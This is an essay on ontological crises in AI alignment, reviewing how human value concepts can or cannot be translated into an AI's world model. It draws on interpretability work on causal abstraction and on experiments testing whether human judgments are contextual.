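An agent may have no translation at all. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model and its goal are both defined in terms of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the new model causes an error that crashes the robot.

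An agent that forces new evidence into its old model can be more dangerous than one that crashes, because a crash at least alerts the owner. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a version of the diamond-making machine that can consider only universes built from classical atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest explanation available to it is that a huge computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the machine's webcam. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, though Arbital says it isn't obvious what it would actually do. LessWrong's overview page *Ontological Crisis* draws a similar contrast. An AI that loses all ability to understand the world would pose no threat, but changes in an AI's world model could also go undetected until they cause harm.

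Humans do something in between, according to Wei Dai. In everyday thinking, we treat ourselves, other people and "dumb matter" as basic items, and pain as a kind of tag attached to a person. When we learn physics, we keep this model and our old values rather than rebuilding our values on particles. We just add rules of thumb that use physics in limited circumstances to improve our predictions. Wei Dai calls this rather clever, because we never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain or as oneself.

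This approach needs no global translation, since each rule of thumb works only in its own circumstances. For the same reason, if a global translation were impossible, people would discover this only when a situation called for several rules at once. Wei Dai doubts that the approach would still work in a future where people have "a zillion copies of themselves" or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. In the three-copies case, it breaks down much sooner, because the pair rules work only until the third copy arrives.

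The LessWrong wiki suggests loss of faith in God as a crisis that humans have come through, but Wei Dai thinks it barely qualifies, because the old world model already includes a world of people and matter in which the number of gods is zero. Particle physics is far more foreign to our values. Wei Dai still hopes someone might find a general algorithm for moving from any world model to any other, which could solve many ethical problems at once. Unless such an algorithm could also report failure, it would have the same weakness as de Blanc's.

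### Too many translations or none

Wei Dai also considers the possibility that the set of solutions "may just be null". Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a translation that follows some principle. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, and there may be no sufficiently principled way to translate them. In that case, the feeling that nothing matters any more could be a legitimate response rather than a mistake.

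A commenter on Wei Dai's post objects that the problem seems severely underdetermined, not overdetermined. If we require only that the robot still collect change in its original surroundings, many translations will work. The commenter doubts that adding requirements would ever make the problem overdetermined, unless we insist that only one translation be possible.

The three-copies case has such a tipping point. Any two of the pair rules leave two complete labellings, and adding the third leaves none, even if nobody demands a unique answer. The commenter may still be right about most values, since people often have only a few firm judgments about unfamiliar cases. But a single extra judgment can leave a concept that had several translations with none, so a designer can't assume that a loosely specified concept can always satisfy another requirement.

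Arbital concentrates on cases with too many translations. It discusses two ways for an AI to identify diamond as its model of the world changes. The AI could look for things that fit a description of diamond's structure and repeat the search after every change, or it could look for whatever causes pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. Both methods may turn up several candidates. Arbital advises against optimising for a probabilistic mix of them, as if the AI were unsure which one was true. It recommends that the AI ask its programmers instead, especially if the candidates call for different strategies.

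Asking the programmers would work well for carbon-14 or for two copies. Because they could see the candidates, they could also tell symmetry from ignorance, a difference the blended map hides. For three copies, however, no labelling meets every pair rule, so a search for one would leave the AI with nothing to ask about. A search for the closest matches would find six labellings, each of which breaks one rule. Programmers shown only these six would probably see ordinary ambiguity, and might choose one without realising that they were overruling a judgment. The AI should therefore tell them which rule each candidate breaks. If it asks about each pair separately, it should also compare the answers, since the programmers could answer every question confidently without noticing a conflict.

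Arbital points out that asking also requires the AI to find its programmers in the new model. If its instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask. The error-recovery procedure therefore depends on a translation too, although the designers need only a translation of "programmer" that works in the situations where the AI asks questions. Even in those situations, if programmers have been copied, the AI might have to decide which of them has the authority to answer.

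Arbital also suggests separating the formal part of translation from the moral part. For instance, researchers could first work out how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and leave carbon-14 for later. This makes sense when a concept has a clear core and a few doubtful cases. But in the three-copies case, people judge every pair without hesitation, and the difficulty comes from combining their judgments, so a method that handled the clear cases first would fail before it reached the cases it had postponed.

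### Allowing for no answer

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explicitly allows a translation to fail. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, "if any", in the world or in another model correspond to the variables in a person's model, and says the problem can be solved "definitely not always". Someone can have a clear idea of a perpetual motion machine, but the idea probably refers to nothing. The concept of a tree, by contrast, picks out a pattern that even aliens with a very different model could recognise, because examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth wants a method that determines whether a variable corresponds to anything and, if so, to what. Wentworth's later work with Lorell on natural latents gives conditions that guarantee a match.

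When there is no match, people's ratings can't reliably replace the translation. Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is quietly happening, and people probably won't notice it in the pictures. They mark down only the worlds whose pictures include mass graves, perhaps in news broadcasts, so the AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because people can't predict everything the actions will do, and some actions may not fit their world model at all.

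The words "if any" apply to one variable at a time, so they fit the copies poorly. A method that looked for a context-free meaning of "a is the original" would correctly find none, just as it would for "the ghost is happy". But people have a workable rule for every pair of copies and none for finding ghosts. An AI given the same result in both cases might abandon the pair rules, even when only two copies were present. The method would also need to report the contexts in which the concept still works.

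Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), notes that there may be no good translation between two world models. In that case, Demski wants the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best translation available. This rules out de Blanc's procedure as it stands, because it always uses the best map it finds. Ideally, graceful failure would follow from how designers define the AI's target, without a separate safeguard. Demski presents this as an aim and doesn't give an algorithm for it.

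Depression is an example of a concept whose best available translation may not be good enough. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. Demski imagines an AI that understands all these problems and their links but has no variable for depression, while the humans it serves can think only in terms of the single condition. The AI shouldn't simply convince people that they are cured or limit itself to their cruder model.

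Demski instead proposes judging the AI from the point of view of the people it helps. They should have reason to believe that its estimates track the true level of depression, even where their own don't. In the same way, someone may reasonably believe that an outstanding psychiatrist recognises depression better than they do, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. People would therefore decide what counts as a better model of a concept that may not correspond to any single thing in the world.

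This test gives different results for the copies depending on what people consider. If they look at one pair at a time, an AI that stores a separate answer for each pair could earn their trust every time. If they look at all three pairs together, they should realise that no estimate of "a is the original" can track a true value that holds across the pairs, because the rules allow no such value. Demski would probably want the AI to help people think about this, as in a variation on Wentworth's ghosts example. Suppose people justify honesty and diligence by saying that they please ancestral ghosts, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep the same values, give up everything they had justified through ghosts, or keep only some of it. They may not trust their first reaction and may need philosophical help to choose.

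Recent work on interpretability, which tries to explain why AI systems produce the outputs they do, also recognizes that partial explanations may not combine. Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, studies explanations that each cover only part of a system. A "judge" translates the system's inputs and outputs into terms humans understand, and may merge several inputs into one. Wang proves that two explanations of the whole system make the same predictions if they do so on every part. But explanations of the parts can agree wherever they overlap and still not come from any explanation of the whole.

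Wang's counterexample is a system with four states, s0 to s3. One explanation covers s0, s1 and s2, and another covers s1, s2 and s3. The judge merges the system's two inputs, so no explanation can depend on which input arrives. In the first explanation, the system outputs 0 forever if it starts at s0, and 1 forever if it starts at s1 or s2. In the second, it outputs 1 forever from any of its three states. The explanations agree about s1 and s2, but the system can move to s2 from both s0 and s3. In a single explanation of all four states, s2 would have to lead to 0s when reached from s0 and to 1s when reached from s3, which is impossible.

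This failure can occur with only two contexts, whereas with lists of admissible answers it takes at least three. Two are enough because Wang's comparison covers only runs that start in the overlap. It misses runs that enter from outside, where the two explanations conflict.

Wang also studies explanations without memory, in which each input leads directly to an output. Under some technical conditions, these always combine unless the judge merges inputs from separate regions and the same separation persists for similar groups of inputs. The system can then treat the two regions differently. The explanation of each region may be correct, but because the regions never meet, no comparison can show that the same human description covers two different behaviours. If this carries over to values, human words that lump together very different states of an AI's model need particular care.

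Wang writes about explanations, not values, and doesn't discuss what an AI should do when explanations fail to combine. The counterexample still suggests that designers comparing local translations should check what each one implies both when the AI starts in a shared state and when its actions bring about that state from outside the overlap.

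## Whether the translation is at fault: how many maps are allowed

When designers find no global translation, they have shown only that none exists among the maps they considered. If they allow too few kinds of map, they may blame the human concept for a failure caused by their own restriction. If they allow any map at all, they will nearly always find one, even if the AI's world model contains nothing like the concept. Researchers who look for human-readable variables inside neural networks have met both problems, and they have a precise test of whether a map works.

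### What a good map preserves

The test comes from *causal abstraction*, a relation in which a simpler causal model matches a more detailed one under corresponding interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means computing all the values in order. An intervention overrides some of the rules, usually by holding a variable at a fixed value.

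Let L be the detailed model, such as an AI's, and H the simpler one, such as a human's. An *alignment map*, τ, reads the variables of H off the states of L. Another map, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The models match if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

A designer can intervene on the AI's model, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the human model. Both methods must give the same answer. In the example of the two medicines, the translation of "pain" fails this test when a doctor gives both medicines.

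Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a version without interventions as a definition of interpretability. They note that nobody can check it case by case, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have more than 10³⁰ combinations, so designers can test only a sample.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the equation does not specify where in the detailed model each human variable is. *Constructive abstraction* specifies this by dividing the detailed model's variables into separate blocks. The map computes each variable of the simpler model from its own block alone and does not use any remaining variables.

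For example, consider the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A simple model of this task has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it answers "yes" if the two variables agree. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that does this task with numbers. For the first pair, one neuron computes how far the first number exceeds the second, another computes how far the second exceeds the first, and each outputs 0 instead of a negative result. Both neurons are therefore at 0 if the numbers match, and otherwise exactly one is positive. These two neurons form the block for "the first pair matches", and the map only has to check whether they are equal.

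To test such a map, researchers run the network on an input in which the first pair differs, then copy the values of that block into a run in which both pairs match. This swap changes the simple model's answer from "yes" to "no", so the network's answer should change too. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the simple model's answer. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%.

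### Too few maps

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose a network stores one quantity as the sum of two neurons' values and another as their difference. You can't read either quantity from one neuron alone, but rotating the coordinate axes by 45 degrees gives each quantity its own axis. Geiger and colleagues describe a real case, a network trained on the task with two pairs. Researchers found no constructive abstraction when they divided up the neurons themselves, but they found one when they allowed rotations of a hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations.

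A similar false alarm arose when several groups trained classifiers to tell from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Classifiers trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Australia". A designer could have concluded that the model has two unrelated notions of truth, one for affirmative statements and one for negated ones.

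Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a direction that works for both. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + v·G + v·s·P,

where μ is the average for the topic, v is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P also tracks truth, but it reverses when the sentence contains "not". A classifier trained only on affirmative statements can't tell G and P apart, so it tends to learn their sum.

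If G and P are at right angles and have lengths g and p, their sum separates true from false affirmative statements by an amount proportional to g² + p², but separates negated ones by an amount proportional to only g² − p². The sum therefore can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones when g and p are equal, and it scores the false ones higher when p is larger. Using G alone avoids this problem. In the tests by Bürger and colleagues, a random true statement scored higher along G than a random false one about 98% of the time, whether or not the statements were negated.

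In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) observed the whole progression within a single model. In an early layer, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%, and classifiers trained on affirmative statements got negated ones backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, the shares were about equal. In the middle layers, G had the larger share, and the same kind of classifier worked well on negated statements. The apparent conflict therefore depended partly on which layer researchers studied.

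Other failures have persisted after a wider search for a map. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained on seven datasets point in largely unrelated directions. Training on a mixture of tasks didn't fix this, and no weighted combination of the directions for other tasks recovered the best direction for a new one. Poulis and colleagues found that classifiers trained on simple facts do much worse on statements that require several steps of counting or arithmetic. The models may have no single representation of truth, or they may have one that a linear classifier can't read. It may also sit in different layers for different tasks. Because these failures rule out only one family of maps, they don't show that the concept of truth is incoherent, and the same failures with "wellbeing" wouldn't show that wellbeing is incoherent either.

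### Too many maps

The obvious remedy is to allow more kinds of map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the maps, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any neural network that meets a few conditions. Their result concerns interventions that insert only values some input would have produced, the kind researchers usually use to test maps.

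The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must lead to different hidden states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. In every layer, each possible output must follow from some hidden state. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one extra neuron in each layer. The network must also perform the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable, and they show that transformers, the networks behind language models, almost surely meet the second condition when their weights are random.

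The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since each hidden state identifies the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have and return it as the value stored in the network. When a researcher changes that value, the map selects a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, which must exist under the proof's assumptions. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs to have enough distinct states.

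Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, which reached over 80% accuracy on the task with two pairs when the networks had random weights. They then trained maps for language models on indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The maps matched the algorithm to randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy, although such models can't do the task.

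Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. A map that works is therefore some evidence that the network has learned the algorithm if the map is simple, but very little if it is complex.

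Even with powerful maps, a failed search doesn't prove that no map exists. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues looked for an algorithm that begins by copying the first of the four objects, and none of their maps did much better than 50%. They attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the network's hidden states seemed to contain the information.

This matters for values because a designer who accepts any map could find "this person has consented" in a network with random weights. The translation might pass every test on the available examples, but the tests would measure the translator's skill rather than anything the AI represents. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued similarly that if we choose the mapping freely enough, even an ordinary physical object can count as running a program.

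### Many maps that all work

A moderate class can still contain too many successful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks so that they could list the possible explanations of each one. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on (the pair rule requires the same of two people's labels). The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, but 85 different parts of it could compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and each part had about 536 consistent readings, on average, as a circuit of logic gates. They also searched the network for places that matched either of two candidate algorithms under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

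As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that conflicting translations can fit everything a speaker says, an argument Wentworth and Lorell also take up. These results show that the same thing can easily happen in a neural network.

With XOR, the choice of explanation may not matter much, because every explanation gives the right output for all four possible inputs. But nobody can list all the situations in which an AI might affect someone's wellbeing, so two translations could agree on every situation that designers test and then lead to opposite actions in a new one.

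When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, up to about four gates. If translations of values behave similarly, each additional context in which a translation has to work should rule out some candidates. But an additional context can also rule out all of them, as the third pair rule does for the copies.

### Grounds for ruling maps out

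Designers therefore need a reason to allow some maps and forbid others, and they should settle on it before they know which maps will succeed. Behaviour under intervention, which causal abstraction tests, is a natural candidate. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that passing such tests isn't enough, even for linear maps.

They imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can treat the diagonal between this direction and the neuron as a single variable. If a researcher copies the value of this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the difference in the gender neuron moves the state along the diagonal, which also pushes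 the verb towards the plural. The test then wrongly suggests that the model chooses plural verbs for women.

The researchers also found such "parasite features" in real language models. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and their map appeared to locate the variable that records whether to carry the one. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. This is strong evidence of a parasite feature but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. Designers could check a translation of "consent" the same way, by deleting whatever supposedly represents consent and seeing whether the AI still treats people who have consented differently from people who haven't.

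The training results support preferring simple maps. Geiger and colleagues also discuss an independent justification for linear maps, which is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored in a linear form, so the network plausibly uses it. But the maps in *Parasite Features* were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations, and some small networks store sequences in ways that no linear map can recover. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity wasn't enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. It would be hard to justify choosing one theory of someone's wellbeing over another for that kind of reason.

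Success on unseen cases is the most convincing of these criteria, because designers most need to know how the AI will behave in situations they haven't tested. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child really uses the simple algorithm, they should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. Sutter and colleagues tested their powerful maps in a similar way, using sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Accuracy was low, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the training names.

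For values, a test on unseen cases requires human verdicts that the designers held back while looking for a map. This works where people have clear opinions. People have no verdict about all three copies together, so the test can't show designers how to handle that case, but it can help determine what people mean when they judge a pair.

### Labels and rankings

The AI can already tell the three copies apart perfectly and still no labelling works, so a more powerful way of reading its world model wouldn't help. But designers can change the form of the answer a translation gives.

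The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that an earlier person is identical to their *closest continuer*, the later person who most closely continues their life, if that person is close enough. For a pair a and b, designers could use this idea to read "a is the original" as "a is the closer continuer of the two". The translation then has to rank the three people instead of labelling them. Any ranking without ties satisfies every pair rule, because exactly one member of each pair ranks higher.

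| What the translation provides | Possible translations | Number that satisfy all three pair rules |
|---|---|---|
| A label for each person | 8 | 0 |
| A ranking of the three people | 6 | 6 |
| An independent choice for each pair | 8 | 8 |

Like the unlimited maps of Sutter and colleagues, independent choices fit whatever people say about the pairs, even choices that run in a circle, so they explain nothing. A ranking can turn out to be wrong, because it predicts that people who choose a over b and b over c will also choose a over c. Designers can test this prediction by holding back the verdict on a and c.

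Three copies provide only a weak test, because choices fail it only if they run in a circle. With four copies, 24 of the 64 possible sets of choices fit some ranking. With five, only 120 of 1,024 do, so people choosing at random would look consistent about 12% of the time.

Rankings can also explain frequencies that labels can't. No ranking puts a above b, b above c and c above a, and no ranking reverses all three. So in any population of people with fixed rankings, the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a add up to between 1 and 2. If people choose each member of a pair half the time, the sum is 1.5, and a population divided equally among the six rankings produces these frequencies. If each of the three probabilities were 0.9, the sum would be 2.7, which rankings couldn't explain either.

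Ties are a more serious difficulty. In Nozick's theory, if two continuers are equally close and nobody is closer, neither is the earlier person. A machine that makes three perfect copies would produce such a tie, but the pair rule requires people to choose someone. They would then have to rank the continuers by some difference they care about, such as who has the earlier person's body, or choose arbitrarily.

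The ranking also changes what "original" means when all three are present. Suppose a is closest to the earlier person, then b, then c. Nozick's theory would identify the earlier person with a alone. Neither b nor c would be the original, so the rule for that pair would fail if "original" were still a label. The rule holds only if "original" means "the closer of the people we are comparing".

Whether this recovers what people meant depends on how they use the word, because a ranking and a set of independent choices can agree on every pair. Suppose people judge b to be the original when the only other candidate is c, and then learn of a closer candidate, a. If they readily transfer the savings to a, they were probably comparing claims all along. If they insist that a's existence can't affect who b is, they were using a label, and the ranking replaces their concept with a different one. The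 finding that people's choice of a single individual depended on the other candidates favours the comparative reading. But no fixed ranking would fit if the arrival of a third person reversed the order of the other two.

The answer may also differ from one use of the concept to another. A bank that has to release the savings needs to know who has the best claim, so a ranking is enough. Someone about to enter the copying machine may want to know whether they will wake up as a, and hearing that a will have a better claim than b doesn't answer that question. So an AI could rely on the ranking at the bank without being entitled to use it to reassure that person.

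If people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and stand by those choices after seeing all three options together, a ranking can't reconcile them either. Designers could still record a separate choice for each pair, but they would no longer have reason to think the choices followed a single hidden standard.

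## Whether the human concept is at fault: do human judgments fit together by themselves

Designers can test a human concept without involving an AI by asking people about it in several contexts and checking whether one account covers all the answers. For the three copies, one group of respondents would judge a and b, another b and c, and a third a and c. If no single account covers their answers, designers can't find one by reading the AI's world model better, because the answers conflict before any translation begins.

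### Why changed answers are not enough

People rarely answer a question the same way in every context. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala, 2015) discusses an experiment in which 81 people chose between two animals and between two animal sounds. They picked a tiger over a cat 86% of the time when the choice of sounds was growls or whinnies, but only 23% of the time when it was snorts or meows. People picked an animal and a sound that went together, such as a tiger and a growl or a cat and a meow, so the difference doesn't make anyone's concept of a tiger incoherent.

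Such data are incompatible, because answers to the same question differ between two contexts. A test that assumes compatible data will report a failure whatever the reason for the difference. Dzhafarov, Kujala and others call this kind of change a direct influence in their theory, *Contextuality-by-Default*. They subtract it from the data and check whether any conflict is left.

The theory treats the answers to one question in two contexts as two separate variables, and we calculate how often they could agree. Suppose people judge a to be the original 60% of the time beside b and 50% of the time beside c. If both answers came from the same respondent, they could agree at most 90% of the time. We calculate this maximum for each of a, b and c. If all three maxima can hold at once, given how the answers within each pair are correlated, direct influence is enough to explain the data. If they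 can't, the data count as contextual under the theory.

For three contexts in a loop, there is a simple formula. Count "original" as +1 and "copy" as −1, and let ⟨ab⟩ be the average product of the two labels when people judge a and b. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, give a criterion under which the data are contextual if and only if

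D = s − 1 − Δ > 0.

Here s measures how strongly the answers conflict around the loop. It is the largest value that ±⟨ab⟩ ± ⟨bc⟩ ± ⟨ca⟩ can take with an odd number of minus signs. Δ measures direct influence. It is the sum of three differences, one for each person, between that person's average labels in their two pairs.

If people always name exactly one original, every product is −1, so s is 3 and D is 2 − Δ. If they do so with probability p, where p is above one half, D is 6p − 4 − Δ. Without direct influence, Δ is 0 and D is positive when p exceeds 2/3, the same limit derived earlier for compatible data.

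Now suppose that p is still 0.9, but people lean towards a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each of a, b and c is labelled the original 62.5% of the time in one pair and 37.5% of the time in the other. The average labels are therefore 0.25 and −0.25, a difference of 0.5 for each of the three, so Δ is 1.5. D is then −0.1, which means that under this test the whole conflict is attributed to direct influence.

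A stronger lean lowers D further. If everyone picked in that circle every time, D would be −4, even though no labelling or ranking could produce those picks. A negative D therefore shows only that direct influence could explain a failure to glue, not that people's judgments do glue. Designers who want a context-free label should also look at Δ. Whenever Δ is above zero, any such label gets the frequencies wrong in at least one context, and designers need a reason to treat that context's answers as the distorted ones.

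### Experiments on human judgment

Early searches found nothing beyond direct influence. Dzhafarov and colleagues calculated D for several kinds of data, adjusting the formula for the number of contexts. D was −3.357 for the animal experiment. It was −1.233 for an experiment in which groups of about 50 people looked at a drawing, tilted at three angles, of a staircase that seems to flip between two orientations. For 23 ambiguous phrases such as "apple chip", which 61 to 65 people interpreted after seeing various priming words, D ranged from −2.882 to −0.418. D was never positive in seven experiments in which a few participants adjusted dots, circles or shapes to match a target.

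The review also covered 73 polls that asked two questions in both orders. All but six gave a negative D, and Dzhafarov and colleagues didn't consider any of the six good evidence of contextuality. The result most suggestive of contextuality had a D of 0.063 and a p-value of 0.008, but 73 tests at the 1% level have a 52% chance of producing at least one false positive. Dzhafarov and colleagues proposed, as a working hypothesis, that human behaviour is never contextual in this sense.

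Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) then refuted that hypothesis in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*. They told 1,799 online respondents about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Troll is unattractive and evil, the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil, and the Old Finn Woman is unattractive and kind. Each respondent chose either between Gerda and the Troll or between the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman. They also chose either between "beautiful" and "unattractive" or between "kind" and "evil". The two choices had to match the story.

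No one could settle all four choices in advance, because they conflict. Someone who picks Gerda must pick "beautiful" and "kind", but "beautiful" then requires the Snow Queen, who requires "evil", which contradicts "kind". Among respondents who followed the story, D was 0.452, with a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.226 to 0.668. When the analysis also included the roughly 8% who made a mismatched choice, D was 0.279, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.506.

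Cervantes and Dzhafarov argue that the design didn't force this result. The story fixes s at its maximum, but respondents choose how often to pick each character, which determines Δ. Shifting their proportions by seven percentage points lowers D to −0.004, and about two-thirds of randomly generated data sets consistent with the story aren't contextual. Still, the story created the conflict around the loop, and the respondents' choices only kept direct influence small enough for that conflict to show.

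The story is consistent, so the result doesn't reveal a defect in anyone's concept of beauty either. A conflict appears only because the analysis treats "beautiful or unattractive?" as the same question whichever characters are offered, although Cervantes and Dzhafarov say that its meaning changes with the characters. If beauty were recorded separately for each character, a single list of facts would cover everything. Before designers conclude that a value concept is at fault, they should check that the question is the same in both contexts.

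Basieva and colleagues ran six further experiments with 6,192 online participants, who advised a fictional Alice and saw only one context per experiment. In one experiment, Alice orders two courses out of a starter, a main course and a dessert, and doesn't want both to be high-calorie or both low-calorie. This is the pair rule with "high-calorie" instead of "original". The survey rejected any answer that broke the rule, so s was 3 and D was 2 − Δ.

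Participants chose a high-calorie starter 34.9% of the time when it was paired with a main course and 34.7% when it was paired with a dessert. They chose a high-calorie main course 65.1% of the time with a starter and 65.8% with a dessert. Their dessert choices changed much more, from 34.2% high-calorie with a main course to 65.3% with a starter. Each difference in average label is twice the difference in frequency, so Δ is about 0.64 and D is about 1.36. D was also positive in the other three experiments with three contexts and in one of the two with four contexts, the one in which Alice chose directions on a walk. In the other four-context experiment, about coloured shapes, D was −0.984, so the rules alone don't guarantee a positive result.

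The meals also show why a positive D is weak evidence of incoherence. Most participants gave the calories to the main course over either of the others, and to the dessert over the starter, so the majority choices form a ranking. As with the copies, fixed rankings can explain the choices if the probabilities around the loop (main course over dessert, dessert over starter, and starter over main course) add up to between 1 and 2, and here they add up to 1.66. Basieva and colleagues didn't test rankings, but the same calculation with their published frequencies shows that fixed rankings could explain all four experiments.

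| Experiment | Direct influence Δ | D | Sum of the three probabilities around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 0.639 | 1.361 | 1.660 |
| Clothes | 0.560 | 1.440 | 1.640 |
| Presents | 0.452 | 1.548 | 1.449 |
| Exercises | 0.777 | 1.223 | 1.476 |

Basieva and colleagues describe another ordinary explanation, a model in which each participant has a complete labelling of the three courses in mind. If the labelling gives the two courses on offer the same label, the participant picks one of the allowed combinations at random. This model can fit all four experiments exactly. People could therefore hold a consistent view of all three options and still produce contextual data by following the instructions.

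Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, point out an even simpler strategy of choosing one course at random and then making the opposite choice for the other. With this strategy Δ is zero and D reaches its maximum of 2, even though one choice determines the other. Averages can't reveal this kind of influence. Two fair coins that always match when tossed together still each come up heads half the time. Yearsley and Halliwell build a probability model with this kind of influence that reproduces the results of Basieva and colleagues, and they suspect that no psychological experiment could rule out such influences, because psychology has no equivalent of the physical principle that stops distant particles from affecting each other.

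Cervantes and Dzhafarov define direct influence as a difference in frequencies, whatever causes it, so a hidden influence doesn't change their conclusion that the data are contextual. But designers need to know why the answers conflict. If a survey asks which of two copies is the original, a respondent with no opinion may pick one at random and call the other a copy because the survey requires an answer of that form. The pair rule would then come from the survey. To find out whether people hold it, designers would have to let them answer "both" or "neither".

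### Tests on language

In a small study, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield gave respondents a story about two animals of the same species. One of them is very hungry, and after a while one of them is no longer hungry or, in some versions, no longer alive. The species was either cannibalistic or herbivorous, which made four versions in all. Respondents decided whether both mentions of "one of them" referred to the same animal. When the species was cannibalistic and one animal was no longer alive, 91% chose different animals. In the other three versions, 69% to 80% chose the same animal.

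The task treated A and B as interchangeable, which removed direct influence on the averages but didn't determine how the phrases should go together. The 348 valid responses exceeded the limit for a single joint distribution by 0.192, with a standard deviation of 0.176, and 87% of the samples exceeded it when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data. This is suggestive but weak evidence from a single story. Daphne Wang (2024), in *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes*, also reports that data on phrases made of two ambiguous words can be contextual.

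The largest study tested a language model instead of people. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, generated nearly 52 million sets of three sentences and had the model BERT fill in a missing noun. In one set, the noun is either "apple" or "strawberry". In the first sentence one fruit is red and "the same one" is round, in the second one is round and "the same one" is sweet, and in the third one is sweet and "the other one" is red. Under Contextuality-by-Default, 71.1% of the sets were contextual. However, the template created the conflict by using "same" twice and "other" once. BERT's answers determined only how evenly the probability was divided between the two nouns, so the result is little evidence about BERT's concepts and no evidence about human ones.

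Only 0.148% of the same sets counted as contextual under a stricter test. This test uses the *signalling fraction*, the smallest share of the data that direct influence must account for. For three contexts with rules this rigid, the fraction must be below 1/6. None of the four three-context experiments by Basieva and colleagues would count as contextual under this test, since their published frequencies give signalling fractions from 0.23 to 0.39. Lo and colleagues suggest that the two tests capture different aspects of contextuality, so designers should choose a test before they collect the data.

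### Choices that run in circles

Research on preferences comes closer to values, because it records what people want. Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a set that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Some people ignored the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but took the better odds when choosing between the two extremes. Their preferences therefore formed a cycle. But Tversky had selected participants who had already shown signs of this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

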